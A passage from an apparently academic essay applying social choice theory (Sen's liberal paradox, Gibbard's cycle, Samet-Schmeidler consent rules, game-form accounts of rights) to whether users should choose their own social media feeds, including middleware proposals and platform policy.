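Giving people more settings on one platform is a weaker remedy than letting them change providers. Most people leave settings alone, and those who adjust them still rely on the platform for nearly everything else. Someone who enjoys two cooking channels cannot ask for a third they have never heard of. The recommender has to predict what they would like, and the best evidence is what people with similar tastes have watched. The system's designers also decide which options users can choose from.

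Competition would put pressure on those earlier decisions too. Dissatisfied customers can usually switch brands, but someone who dislikes Facebook's recommendations cannot get a different feed of the same friends and posts elsewhere, and Facebook earns its money from advertisers. If other companies could build such feeds, Facebook would have to offer something that people liked at least as much. A rival might charge a subscription instead of showing ads. Facebook would have little reason to share its data with rivals, so governments would probably have to require it. Singh would also bar platforms from offering their own recommendation algorithms, because users might otherwise stay with a familiar brand or the default.

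Competition works less well when people cannot tell what a product is doing to them. A bad recommendation is easy to notice, but a feed that gradually changes someone's habits or beliefs may keep its customers for years. Independent auditors could look for such effects, although readers would then have to decide which auditors to trust. The three assumptions do not cover this problem. The proof takes each person's ranking of feeds as given and shows that free choice satisfies it. An efficient outcome is less valuable if the feed has shaped that ranking.

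### What advocates concede about third parties

Zuckerman and Brickman accept that middleware can harm people other than its user, and they propose asking who gains and who loses from each product. For Block Party, they conclude that users, advertisers and the platform benefit and that only harassers lose. Grayjay, an app that gathers videos from eight platforms into one feed and strips out YouTube's advertisements, is harder to defend. Its users gain, but YouTube, its advertisers and the video makers who receive a share of the advertising revenue lose. Grayjay's developers would prefer video makers to live on subscriptions. Zuckerman and Brickman reply that this would help only the few who already use subscription platforms that work with the app, and would hurt many others now.

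Grayjay doesn't change anyone else's feed, at least at first, so it seems to satisfy separate control. But creators lose income, and a list of everyone's feeds doesn't include that loss. If creators then make fewer videos, other people's feeds do change, because there is less to recommend. Zuckerman and Brickman would let the US Federal Trade Commission weigh such harms against the benefits under its existing power over unfair business practices, so whose losses count would be a public decision.

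One person's choice of feed can also affect another's privacy. Keller imagines a cousin who shares breastfeeding photographs with a limited list of friends on Facebook. If one of those friends hires an outside company to arrange their feed, the company may need to see the photographs, though the cousin never agreed to this. Fukuyama's group would keep private posts from these middleware companies. Keller thinks this is a good answer for privacy, but estimates that a provider might then miss posts from more than 80% of Facebook users. The friend's choice doesn't change the cousin's own feed, so her objection concerns who holds her data.

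In their 2024 report, Hogg and colleagues concede more than the earlier advocates did. Users might choose filters that permit or even encourage abuse, and people might stop voicing unpopular opinions for fear of landing on a shared blocklist. To limit polarization, the report suggests measuring whether each filter brings divided groups together or drives them further apart. Regulators or standards bodies could then reward the better filters, warn users about the worse ones, or in extreme cases exclude those filters from some platforms. The proposal leaves open who would choose the measures and set the thresholds, though the report suggests public deliberation for the most controversial questions. Users would pick their own filters, but someone would first have to decide for all of them which filters were available.

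### When the harm is in other people's feeds

Suppose that a post falsely accuses Cal, the reporter from the earlier example, of taking bribes. Cal can hide it from himself, but the harm comes from his editor and neighbours reading it in their feeds, which he doesn't control. Hogg and colleagues accept that hiding harassment or published private details from the target achieves little while others can still see them. Cal has an obvious reason to care what others see, so he violates the proof's assumption of private preferences. Which complaints of this kind deserve weight is a separate moral question.

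Advocates reply that the law and the platforms' own rules would still apply if users chose their feeds. Fukuyama (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, wants the large platforms to continue the difficult and costly work of removing pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement, and middleware would "ride on top of" that. Cal could still sue for defamation, and if the platform took the post down, it would disappear from every feed, whatever filters people used. Sara Collins, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, used a similar point in 2021 to object to relying on user control, arguing that copyright takedowns and community standards work only if users have no choice about them.

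This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up part of the original claim. If some rules bind every reader, somebody has to set them for readers who disagree about what they should be. User choice then leaves fewer questions that need a common answer, but it still leaves some.

How well the reply protects Cal depends on those common rules. In the United States, section 230 generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts, so Cal may have a claim against the author but none against the platform. On networks of independently run servers, one server cannot remove what another shares, and Hogg and colleagues say that even explicitly illegal material is much more likely to stay up there. Fukuyama wants platforms to police nonpolitical content and middleware to handle political content, but admits that the line between them is hard to draw when sport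 and mask-wearing have become political. He also leaves open whether middleware should be able to block political posts or only label them.

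## The view that individual control is itself an aggregation rule

One branch of social choice theory treats personal choice as a way of combining votes, whereas advocates of user-chosen feeds usually present it as an alternative to collective decisions. Theorists in this branch imagine that all members of a society vote on which of them should belong to some group, and ask which methods of combining the votes meet certain reasonable conditions. One such method is the liberal rule, under which each person's own vote decides whether they belong.

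*Between Liberalism and Democracy* (Samet and Schmeidler, 1998) presents the version closest to feeds. In its model, everyone votes on who should have a given permission, such as permission to read a particular book, and the outcome is the set of people who get it. If the permission is to see a certain channel, each outcome is a social state because it lists who sees the channel. Ana and Ben's table had four such states. With five users, there would be 2⁵ = 32.

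Sen's framework starts from people's rankings of the states and lets a decisive person's preference between two states determine how society ranks them. In Samet and Schmeidler's model, each voter submits only a list of who should see the channel. A voter has a right if their vote can fix some part of the outcome however the others vote. The model contains no social ranking, so Sen's cycle cannot arise in it.

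### Four axioms and one family of rules

Suppose there are *n* users. Let *P*ᵢⱼ = 1 if user *i* votes that user *j* may see the channel, and *P*ᵢⱼ = 0 if *i* votes against. The full table of votes, *P*, has a row for each voter and a column for each person they vote on, so *P*ⱼⱼ is *j*'s vote about themselves. A rule *f* turns the table into a list *f*(*P*) = (*f*₁(*P*), …, *f*ₙ(*P*)), with a 1 for everyone who may see the channel and a 0 for everyone else. Samet and Schmeidler impose four axioms:

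- Monotonicity: extra yes votes never cost anybody the permission. If *P* ≥ *P*′ in every entry, then *f*(*P*) ≥ *f*(*P*′).
- Independence: only the votes about a person affect that person's result. If *P* and *P*′ have the same column *j*, then *f*ⱼ(*P*) = *f*ⱼ(*P*′).
- Duality: asking who may see the channel and asking who may not must lead to the same division. If 1 − *P* is the table with every vote reversed, then *f*(1 − *P*) = 1 − *f*(*P*).
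- Symmetry: names make no difference. If π shuffles the names, and πP is the table with its rows and columns shuffled together, then *f*(πP) = π*f*(*P*).

They proved that the rules satisfying all four form a single family, indexed by a whole number *s* between 1 and *n*/2 + 1, which they call the support. Under the rule with support *s*, *f*ⱼ(*P*) = *P*ⱼⱼ exactly when at least *s* people, including *j*, vote the same way as *j* about *j*. Your vote about yourself stands if at least *s* people, counting you, agree with it, and otherwise you get the opposite.

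In the proof, independence means that a person's result can depend only on the votes in their own column. Symmetry means that the result depends only on the person's own vote and the number of others in that column who voted yes, and that the same formula applies to everyone. Monotonicity turns the formula into a pair of thresholds, one for people who vote themselves in and one for people who vote themselves out, and duality makes the two equal. None of the axioms is redundant. For example, a rule that lets one person decide every case violates only symmetry, and a rule that admits people only by unanimous vote violates only duality.

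### Five users vote on one feed

Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eli vote on whether Dee may see the partisan channel. Dee and Ben vote yes and the other three vote no, so Dee's vote about herself has two supporters, including Dee.

| Support | What Dee's vote needs in order to stand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1 | Nobody else's agreement | Dee sees the channel |
| *s* = 2 | Agreement from one other person | Dee sees the channel |
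| *s* = 3 | Agreement from two other people | Dee does not see the channel |

At *s* = 1 this is the liberal rule, since Dee always agrees with herself. At *s* = 3 it is simple majority rule, and Dee's vote counts for no more than Eli's. (With an even number of users, a majority of the other people decides at the top value of *s*, regardless of the person's own vote.) The rule in the middle has counterparts in politics, such as getting on a ballot. Samet and Schmeidler point out that people usually can't put themselves on a ballot alone, but need only a fairly small group of supporters.

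The family stops at *s* = 3 because a higher value could make a yes vote count against the person who cast it, which monotonicity forbids. Suppose *s* were 4, and two of the other users were for letting Dee see the channel and two were against. If she voted yes, only three people, including her, would be in favor, so she would not see it. If she voted no, only three would be against, so she would see it.

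Duality means that at *s* = 3, Dee would get the channel against her will if she and Ben voted no and the others voted yes. This does her little harm if the vote only gives her permission to watch, because she can ignore the channel. It matters much more if the vote decides what the platform puts in her feed.

Dropping duality allows different thresholds for people who vote yes about themselves and people who vote no. Samet and Schmeidler (2003), the published version of their paper, calls the resulting rules "consent rules". *Incentives, Fairness, and Efficiency in Group Identification* (Cho and Saporiti, 2015) restates them as rules under which a person who votes yes about themselves gets in if at least *s* people vote yes, and a person who votes no stays out if at least *t* people vote no. The thresholds must satisfy *s* + *t* ≤ *n* + 2. These are the only rules that satisfy monotonicity,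 independence and symmetry.

With five users, a platform could set *s* = 3 and *t* = 1. Dee could then refuse the channel on her own but would need two other people's agreement to get it, much like the one-way right in the second version of Sen's theorem. If the platform set *s* = 1 and *t* = 3, she could get the channel on her own but would need two others to agree before she could refuse it. Most people would probably want the first arrangement for violent material and might accept the second for emergency alerts. The axioms allow both, along with the liberal rule at *s* = *t* = 1.

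### Axioms that leave only the liberal rule

Other lists of axioms also single out the liberal rule. The philosopher Asa Kasher and the economist Ariel Rubinstein published the first in *On the Question "Who is a J?"* (1997). They were interested in collective identity, such as who counts as a Jew under Israel's Law of Return. They used versions of monotonicity, independence and symmetry, together with a consensus axiom (society must follow a unanimous vote about a person) and what they call the liberal principle. Under that principle, if somebody votes themselves in, the group can't be empty, and if somebody votes themselves out, the group can't include everyone. This alone doesn't guarantee that a person who votes themselves in gets in, but combined with the other four axioms, it gives everyone full control over their own membership.

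Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"*, proved that three of the five axioms (symmetry, independence and the liberal principle) are enough, because they imply the other two. Kasher and Rubinstein had tried to show that every axiom was necessary by giving, for each, a rule that broke only that axiom, but two of their rules broke others as well. One of these admits only people who vote for themselves and nobody else. If all three members of a group vote for the first two members, the rule admits no one, even though everyone supports those two.

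Samet and Schmeidler derive the liberal rule using a self-determination axiom, which requires that once a rule has picked the group, outsiders' opinions about the members make no difference. The rule with *s* = 2 fails this test. Suppose Ben is not allowed to see the channel, and Dee is allowed to only because he voted for her. If he changes his mind about her, she loses access. Only the liberal rule satisfies this axiom together with monotonicity, independence and duality. Ju (2013), in *On the characterization of liberalism by Samet and Schmeidler*, refined this result by dropping monotonicity and letting voters be neutral, and found a larger family of rules in which each person's result still depends only on their opinion about themselves. Without monotonicity, the result need not match what the person wants. A rule that always gave people the opposite of what they asked for would also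 ignore outsiders.

In *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems*, Fioravanti and Tohmé (2019) give a result closer to Sen's minimal liberalism. They require at least two people to be decisive, each about their own case or another particular person's. Only the liberal rule satisfies this along with their other axioms, so nobody has power over anyone else's case.

All these results concern yes-or-no questions, but users choosing a ranking algorithm often have several options. *Multinary group identification* (Cho and Ju, 2017) studies votes that sort people into three or more categories. Its version of independence makes membership of each category depend only on opinions about that category. Under this axiom, a single person's vote must decide each case, and adding symmetry requires that person to be the one being categorized. The support this gives to user choice depends on the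 axioms. *On reaching social consent* (Cho and Moreno-Ternero, 2024) starts from different ones and extends the whole family of consent rules to decisions with more than two possible values.

None of these theorems shows that people ought to control their own feeds. Kasher and Rubinstein make this point by comparison with Arrow's theorem, which nobody reads as an argument for dictatorship. They suggest that someone who dislikes the liberal rule in a particular case should look for the axiom that he or she rejects. Kasher thought that fairness may require the liberal principle for political groups, but that it does not for professional ones. A platform could similarly let users decide whether they see posts about medicine without letting them decide whether their own posts carry a doctor's badge.

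### Honest votes and inefficient outcomes

The liberal rule also belongs to a larger class that Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) describe in *Voting by Committees*. Voters choose any subset of a list of objects, and each object has its own winning coalitions, the groups whose support is enough to get it chosen. Adding people to a winning coalition never makes it lose. In the feed example, one object is "Dee sees the channel". Under the liberal rule, its winning coalitions are all the groups that contain Dee. At *s* = 2, they are the groups that contain Dee and at least one other person, plus the group of all four others. At *s* = 3, they are all the groups of three or more people.

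Barberà and his co-authors proved that these are the only voting schemes that allow every possible outcome and never reward misreporting, as long as preferences are separable. Ana's preferences are separable if her view on whether Dee should see the channel doesn't depend on who else sees it. Independence means Ana's vote about Dee can affect only Dee's result, and monotonicity means it can move that result only in the direction she votes. So if her preferences are separable, an honest vote can move Dee's result only the way she wants, and she gains nothing by misreporting.

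The earlier proof that user choice rewards honesty assumed private preferences. Separability is a much weaker assumption, since it lets people care however much they like about what others see, as long as their opinions about different users don't depend on each other. The liberal rule needs even less, because it ignores votes about other people's feeds. It rewards honesty as long as what the others see doesn't affect whether Ana wants the channel for herself. The lunch companions who wanted matching feeds don't meet even this condition.

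Honest voting doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Aggregation* notes that voting by committees is generally not Pareto efficient. The earlier case of Ana and Ben is an example. Their preferences are separable, but free choice still gave them an outcome they both liked less than another.

Majority voting can fail in the same way. Suppose Dee, Eli and Fay vote on who sees another channel. Each gains 1 from seeing it, loses 3 if one particular person sees it, and gains 1 if the remaining person does. Dee objects to Eli seeing it, Eli to Fay, and Fay to Dee. Under the liberal rule, all three choose to see the channel, so each gets 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Majority rule gives the same result, because two of the three vote for each person to see it. If nobody saw the channel, each would get 0.

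Barberà and colleagues showed that with three or more objects, only dictatorial committees are always efficient, as Ju (2003) reports in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Voting Rules for Separable Weak Orderings*. A dictatorship is efficient because the dictator gets their favourite outcome, so no change could suit everybody better. A platform that wants honest votes on several questions without a dictator has to accept that the outcome will sometimes be worse for everyone than another possible one, whether it lets users decide for themselves or takes a majority vote.

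The platform might not notice from the ballots that everyone would rather nobody saw the channel. Dee votes for herself and Fay to see it and for Eli not to, but her ballot doesn't show that her objection to Eli outweighs the other two wishes combined. Somebody with weaker objections would fill in the same ballot and be glad that all three could watch. Cho and Saporiti use a weaker test of efficiency that relies only on the information in the ballots. By that test, a voting-by-committees rule is efficient as long as nobody's result is fixed in advance. The liberal rule and majority rule both pass, even in this example.

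Samet and Schmeidler show that the liberal rule is efficient, in the ordinary sense, if everyone is "moderately nosy", meaning that they care about their own case first and other people's only second. Any other outcome would change somebody's own case against their wishes, so that person would object.

Even when people care equally about their own viewing and other people's, the liberal rule can violate a stronger Pareto condition, which forbids any outcome that could be improved for one person without making anyone else worse off. Ju (2006), in *Individual Powers and Social Consent*, considers people who give every case the same weight. Suppose Dee wants the channel only for herself, Eli wants it only for himself, and Fay wants nobody to see it. The liberal rule lets Dee and Eli watch. Each gains 1 from their own viewing and loses 1 from the other's, so they would be just as happy if neither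 watched, and Fay would be happier. Under majority rule nobody watches, because no one's viewing gets more than one yes vote. Ju proves that with preferences like these, and with his versions of independence and symmetry, the only rules that are always efficient are very close to majority rule, so a person's view about their own case does little more than break ties.

### Whether the label is trivial

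Someone could accept all of this and still find it unimpressive. The definition of an aggregation rule is broad enough to include a dictatorship, and even a procedure that gives everyone the channel whatever they say. If nothing could fail the test, then passing it tells us nothing about user-chosen feeds. (Nozick's reply that rights are not choices made by society at all is a different objection.)

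The objection is right that calling user choice an aggregation rule doesn't make it coercive or give Ana a claim over Dee's feed. The theorems are more informative than the label because they compare the liberal rule with its alternatives and show what a platform gives up by adopting it. If each of five users could vote on whether each of the five may see the channel, there would be 25 votes. The liberal rule counts the five that people cast about themselves and ignores the other 20. With a thousand users, it would count a thousand votes out of a million. In practice no platform collects the rest, but the outcome is the same whether it ignores Ana's opinion of Dee's feed or never asks for it.

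There are good reasons to discard those votes, but a defender of user choice has to say why Ana's vote about Dee should not count. User choice does not avoid this question, because the rule with *s* = 2 satisfies the same four axioms and counts such votes.

The symmetry axiom already contains part of the answer, because it lets people exchange names only if they also exchange the cases that concern them. This is weaker than ordinary equality between voters, which would seem to favour majority rule. A stricter axiom, anonymity, requires the result to stay the same when Ana and Dee swap ballots but keep their own feeds. The liberal rule fails this test, because Ana's ballot would then decide what Dee sees. Of all the rules that satisfy the four original axioms, only simple majority rule with an odd number of voters passes. The liberal rule is therefore available only if the link between Dee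 and her own feed is allowed to matter before anyone votes.

### Who decides whose question it is

The link between a person and their reading of a book is hard to dispute. Samet and Schmeidler observe that if Adam changes his name to Barry, Adam's reading of the book becomes Barry's, and no relabelling could make it somebody else's. The link between a person and their property is less secure, because it is easy to imagine a society in which the apple I own would not be mine. Samet and Schmeidler suggest that rights may rest on links of this kind, which are more basic than rights because a link doesn't determine how a society should treat it. A link could be a reason to hold someone liable as well as a reason to grant them a right.

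Many decisions about feeds could plausibly belong to more than one person. Suppose Ben replies to Ana's post and Cal is reading the thread. Whether Cal sees the reply could be up to Cal as the reader, Ben as the author, or Ana because she started the conversation. If Ana wants the reply hidden and the other two want it shown, the liberal rule hides it if the decision is Ana's and shows it if the decision is Ben's or Cal's. Bluesky has given Ana much of this decision by letting her hide replies in her own thread.

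Ju's more general model makes this step explicit. It covers any list of yes-or-no issues, and each issue can be linked to a person who has power over it, subject to some level of consent from others. The US president's power to make treaties, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, has the same form. But the possible links are an input to the model. Ju's theorem describes how powers can work once the links are available, so it can't show that a reply belongs to its author.

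The liberal rule can't settle this either, because it counts only the vote of the person a question belongs to, and that person has to be identified first. If Ana and Ben both claim the reply, letting each decide for themselves gives two answers. Somebody else has to assign it, such as the platform, a legislature, a court or the users voting under some other rule. Meta and the state attorneys general made a decision of this kind when they agreed to let American teenagers, but not adults, opt out of Instagram's algorithm.

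Someone also has to draw up the list of options, and the axioms restrict what can be on it. Samet and Schmeidler prove that a rule satisfying independence and symmetry either allows every possible set of people to get the permission or gives everyone the same answer regardless of the votes. Such a rule can't enforce a limit like "at most two of the five", because Dee's result would then depend on votes about Eli. A committee with a fixed number of seats has this problem, as did the filter providers that each needed 50 subscribers to open. Individual control works as a complete rule only after someone has divided the larger decision into questions that people can answer separately.

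The options readers are given matter as much as their right to choose among them. MySky's readers set the weight on constructiveness, but the feed's designers decided what counts as constructive. A reader who defines it differently has to find or build another feed.

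## The view that a right is freedom to act, not power over a social ranking

Samet and Schmeidler's model lets people settle their own cases without ranking whole social states. Nozick had already argued in "Distributive Justice", a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that rights do not belong in such a ranking. In Sen's theorem, Ana's right places one state above another for society as a whole, and Nozick traces the paradox to that step. In his view, people exercise their rights first, and each choice fixes some feature of the world. Society then chooses among the remaining states, if anything is left to decide. For example, once Nozick has chosen to live in Massachusetts, society can no longer choose a social state in which he lives in New York.

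Suppose Ana and Ben each choose feed X or feed Y, and all users vote on whether the platform should display the number of likes on each post. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. If Ana picks X and Ben picks Y, their choices exclude six of these, and the vote decides only whether to display like counts. Even if the users had already ranked all eight states and put one with Ana on feed Y at the top, society takes the highest-ranked state that nobody's choices have excluded.

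In the partisan channel example, the two choices leave only one state, "only Ben", so there is nothing to vote on. No cycle can form, because Ana's right doesn't require society to rank "neither" above "only Ana". But Ana and Ben would both still prefer "only Ana". Nozick considers another scheme, in which society ranks pairs of states and the person with the right picks from the top pair. He objects that this scheme can select a state that everybody likes less than another, but his own proposal can do that too.

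Nozick would probably reply that the alternative is worse. He took Sen's theorem as support for his wider claim that keeping a society in any favoured pattern requires constant interference with people's choices. The claim holds here, since keeping "only Ana" in place would mean overriding both filters indefinitely.

### A cycle from rights alone

The same year, Gibbard published a result that made the ranking approach look worse. Sen's minimal liberalism makes each of two people decisive over a single pair of states. But if Ana may choose between X and Y while Ben uses X, it is hard to see why she should lose that choice when he switches to Y. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, argues similarly that someone who may paint their bedroom walls pink when everyone else's are yellow should also be free to do so when everyone else's are blue. Gibbard therefore made each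 person decisive over every pair of states that differ only in that person's own matter. He proved that no rule can meet this condition for all possible preferences, even if it need not satisfy the Pareto condition.

Say Ana wants the same feed as Ben, so that they can talk about it, and Ben wants a different feed from Ana, so that he can tell her things she hasn't seen. Neither cares about anything else. With Ana's feed written first, their rights produce a cycle in four steps:

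1. (X, X) and (Y, X) differ only in Ana's feed. She prefers the feeds to match, so society must rank (X, X) above (Y, X).
2. (Y, X) and (Y, Y) differ only in Ben's feed. He prefers the feeds to differ, so society must rank (Y, X) above (Y, Y).
3. (Y, Y) and (X, Y) differ only in Ana's feed, so society must rank (Y, Y) above (X, Y).
4. (X, Y) and (X, X) differ only in Ben's feed, so society must rank (X, Y) above (X, X).

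Whichever state society ends up in, somebody was entitled to a different one. This result does not depend on unanimity, because Ana and Ben never both prefer the same state in any pair.

This cycle needs people whose choice for themselves depends on what somebody else has. The channel example has no such people, so even Gibbard's fuller rights cause no cycle there until the Pareto condition comes in. With two feeds, a person can prefer X regardless, prefer Y regardless, want to match the other person or want to differ from them. Of the 16 combinations for two people, only two produce Gibbard's cycle: the one above and its mirror image. Taking away one of the four rights would also break the cycle, but Ana might then control her feed only while Ben was using X. (Gibbard himself proposed letting people waive some of their rights.)

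Without a social ranking, Ana and Ben each choose their own feed. Each gets a payoff of 1 if the two feeds are related in the way that person wants, and 0 otherwise. Ana's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben chooses X | Ben chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses X | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Ana chooses Y | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Game theorists call this matching pennies. From (X, X), Ben would switch to Y, Ana would follow, Ben would switch back to X, and Ana would follow again. The game has no stable outcome in pure strategies, meaning that whichever feeds they choose, one of them will want to switch. If each tosses a coin, each gets what they want half the time, and neither can do better by choosing another way. Still, both feed buttons work in all four cells. Ben may tire of Ana copying him, but she hasn't stopped him from choosing his own feed.

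### Rights as permitted actions

A game form lists the people, the actions open to each, the possible outcomes and the outcome that follows from each combination of actions, but not the people's preferences. According to Suzumura, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors gave the first explicit account of rights along these lines in 1981, and the economist Robert Sugden first used standard game forms for this purpose in 1985. Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura developed the approach in a 1992 article. On their account, having a right means being free to take any permitted action, being owed certain conduct by others, or both. In one of their examples, a party host may invite a guest or not, and the guest, if invited, may come or stay at home. Forcing one's way in with a gun is either excluded from the available actions or leads to prison.

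Gärdenfors represented a right by the sets of outcomes that its holder can guarantee, which helps explain Gibbard's cycle. Ana can guarantee (X, X) or (X, Y) by choosing X, and (Y, X) or (Y, Y) by choosing Y, but she cannot guarantee that the feeds match. Decisiveness over both of her pairs would give her that power, because it rules out (Y, X) and (X, Y), where the feeds differ. Ben's decisiveness would likewise let him guarantee that the feeds differ. They cannot both have these powers, and neither needs them to control their own feed. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura make this argument about clothes, and it is a convincing objection to Gibbard's condition.

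Nozick says that rights are "co-possible", meaning that everyone can exercise theirs at once. Dowding and van Hees (2003), in *The Construction of Rights*, suggest that they are not. For feeds, it depends on how the rights are defined. Ana and Ben can each choose a ranking algorithm at the same time. But suppose Ana may decide who reads her posts and Ben may read any public post. If she blocks him and he looks for her public posts, they can't both exercise their rights. A game form must give an outcome for that combination of actions, and Bluesky's software does so by enforcing the block while Ben is logged in. Ben's right then covers only public posts by people who haven't blocked him, which makes the two rights compatible. That compatibility results from Bluesky's decision, so it can't show that the decision was right.

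### Two people and two shirts

The argument from guarantees applies more to Gibbard's condition than to Sen's weaker one, which gives each person power over only one pair of outcomes. Gaertner and his co-authors gave another example against Sen's condition. A conformist and a nonconformist each own a white shirt and a blue one. They choose at the same time, without knowing each other's preferences. The table shows each outcome's place in the two men's rankings, with the conformist's first.

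| | Nonconformist wears white | Nonconformist wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Conformist wears white | 1st, 3rd | 4th, 2nd |
| Conformist wears blue | 3rd, 1st | 2nd, 4th |

Suppose both are cautious, and each chooses the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad. The conformist could end up with his fourth choice if he wears white, but with nothing worse than his third if he wears blue, so he wears blue. By the same reasoning, the nonconformist wears white. The conformist ends up with his third choice, although he would have had his first if he had worn white.

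Those two outcomes differ only in the conformist's own shirt. If he is decisive over them, society must not end up in the one he likes less while the other is available, so by Sen's definition the outcome violates his right. But he chose his own shirt and nobody interfered. He guessed badly, but he still had the right to choose. Because the example relies on only one person's claim to one pair, the problem remains even under minimal liberalism. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura add that other rankings create the same problem for each of the other pairs, and that the argument doesn't depend on people choosing cautiously.

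Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, trace the problem to decisiveness's implicit assumption that a state society rejects when only two are available must also be rejected when there are more. If the nonconformist owned only a white shirt, and the conformist knew it, the conformist would be choosing directly between two outcomes. He would wear white, and his free choice would agree with Sen's condition. If the nonconformist also had a choice of shirts, the conformist's free choice may not agree with that condition.

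Free choice is also hard to describe as a rule that turns rankings into outcomes. Suppose the same two men become optimists, and each picks the shirt that could give him his best result. Both now wear white, so the outcome has changed even though neither man's ranking has. Pattanaik and Xu use a similar case to argue that the usual framework of social choice has difficulty representing such rights. This answers part of the dispute over whether user choice is an aggregation rule. It is one, the liberal rule, if the inputs are the settings people submit, but people's rankings of social states may not be enough to determine the result.

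An objection to a definition needs only one clear case, and the shirt example provides one, but it is a weaker guide to what happens on a platform. People wear a shirt all day, while Ana can change her feed a minute after learning that she guessed wrong. If her favourite feed doesn't depend on Ben's, as in the channel example, she doesn't need to know what he chose. In practice, the shirt example matters mainly for people who want their feeds to match or differ but can't see each other's settings.

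### Sen's defence

In 1983 Sen replied to Nozick and several other critics. Suzumura reports that Sen interpreted the theorem as being about which states society ought to choose, and that he objected to defining rights only by what people directly control. For example, a Hindu may have a right to cremation according to Hindu rites, but he will be dead by then, so somebody else has to do what he would have chosen. A word filter works a little like this. It hides posts Ana has never seen, so she makes no decision about any of them, and it serves her only if it hides the ones she would have wanted hidden.

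Sugden answered in 1985 that Sen's defence does not work and that Sen had mischaracterized liberty from the start. Pattanaik and Xu cite his examples in which everyone chooses freely and sensibly, yet the outcomes violate some of the most basic conditions of rationality that theorists place on social choice. If so, a rule that meets those conditions cannot also describe what free people will do. It could still describe what a planner should do, and Pattanaik and Xu think Sen's approach owes a good deal to the idea of a planner. Sen's example fits that idea, because someone has to allocate a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between two possible readers.

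Gaertner and his co-authors found Sen's point about direct control persuasive and responded by allowing one person to act for another as the other would have chosen. But they also describe rights that do not depend on their holder's wishes. A would-be martyr might want the government to execute him for being a Hindu, and the government would still violate his rights if it did so.

Suppose a platform removes the feed button but predicts perfectly which feed Ana would have chosen, and shows her that one. Her preference still determines what she sees, as decisiveness requires, but she no longer makes a choice. Most people would say she has lost something. Sen could agree, because he offered decisiveness as a necessary condition for having a right, not a full account of one, and he accepted that it can matter how an outcome comes about. Even so, a feed control lets people choose for themselves,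 which decisiveness does not require.

Sen's view has some support in the republican tradition. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds, roughly, that people are unfree if somebody else can interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (2004) argues that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism and conflicts with the Pareto condition in a similar way. It also argues that republicans cannot easily avoid the conflict by assuming that the preferences that cause it will not occur. A company that can withdraw a feed control at its next update has power over Ana even while the control works. Anyone who thinks this already makes her less free believes that a right requires more than a control that currently works.

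### What remains of the conflict

Treating rights as permitted actions removes the logical contradiction, since society no longer has to rank the states in a cycle. But free choices can still lead to a state that everyone likes less than another, as in the channel example. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura thought the conflict with the Pareto principle would persist under "virtually every plausible concept of individual rights".

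Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, distinguish several senses in which rights can be inconsistent with the Pareto criterion. They give conditions on the game form under which each kind of inconsistency arises. They do this for different equilibrium concepts, which are different ways of predicting the outcome the players will reach. Three pairs of users from the earlier examples show why one has to specify both the sense of inconsistency and the equilibrium concept.

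| What the two users want | Stable outcomes in pure strategies | Would both prefer another state? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana wants to match Ben, who wants to differ | None | No, wherever they end up |
| Lunch companions want matching feeds | Both constructive, or both engagement | Only if both use engagement |
| Ana and Ben each care more about the other's viewing of the channel | "Only Ben" | Yes, "only Ana" |

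The first pair may never settle, but they cannot both do better than they are doing. The lunch companions can leave the engagement feed just by talking, because neither would want to back out once both had switched. Talking is not enough in the channel example, because if Ana promised to watch and Ben promised not to, each would gain by breaking the promise. Samet and Schmeidler, following Riley (1989), take a liberal paradox to mean that for some set of preferences, every equilibrium is inefficient, and only the channel example meets that definition.

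No arrangement of buttons can rule out the third kind of case for all preferences. People may rank states however they like, so in any system where two users have two settings each and the four combinations lead to four different states, the two users can rank those states just as Ana and Ben rank theirs. Everyone else can care only about those two users' feeds and also prefer the state that corresponds to "only Ana". The two users will then choose as Ana and Ben did, and everyone will like the result less than another available state.

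### What it takes to respect a feed right

If the right to choose a feed is a right to a working feed selector, a platform violates it by showing Ana feed Y when she has selected X. The platform doesn't violate her right when Ben picks a different feed, when hardly anyone else picks X, or when she regrets her choice.

A list of who sees what therefore cannot show whether users have the right. Ana and Ben might have (X, Y) because each chose it or because the platform assigned it. Suzumura compares two ways of dividing a cake among three children. Their father can cut three equal pieces and hand them out, or he can let the children discuss how to divide it. The children may also settle on equal pieces, but only the second method gives them a part in the decision. To find out whether a feed control respected people's rights, an auditor would have to change the setting and see whether the feed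 changed.

A button that passes this test may still not be enough. Pattanaik and Xu point out that the right to practise a religion is worth little if an employer can dismiss people for using it. The employer may still dismiss an employee for laziness, so the right seems to depend on the employer's motive, which a game form does not record. One response is to look at the employer's whole policy. If there are two religions, the employer could dismiss the worker whichever one they practise, keep the worker whichever one they practise, or let the decision depend on the religion. A rule can forbid the last kind of policy without mentioning motives, although Pattanaik and Xu admit that this is an indirect way of judging them. A similar rule for feeds would forbid a platform from reducing the reach of a user's posts if the user leaves its default ranking but not if they stay.

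Now suppose that a platform has such a policy and Ana stays with the default. If she would have stayed anyway, Pattanaik and Xu's reasoning suggests that the policy threatens her right but has not violated it. They reach that conclusion about a woman whose husband would punish her for going out unescorted, but who would not want to do so anyway. If Ana stays only because she fears losing her audience, the platform has violated her right. Her setting is the same in both cases. Game forms define the right without mentioning preferences, but we may still need to know people's preferences to tell whether somebody has violated it.

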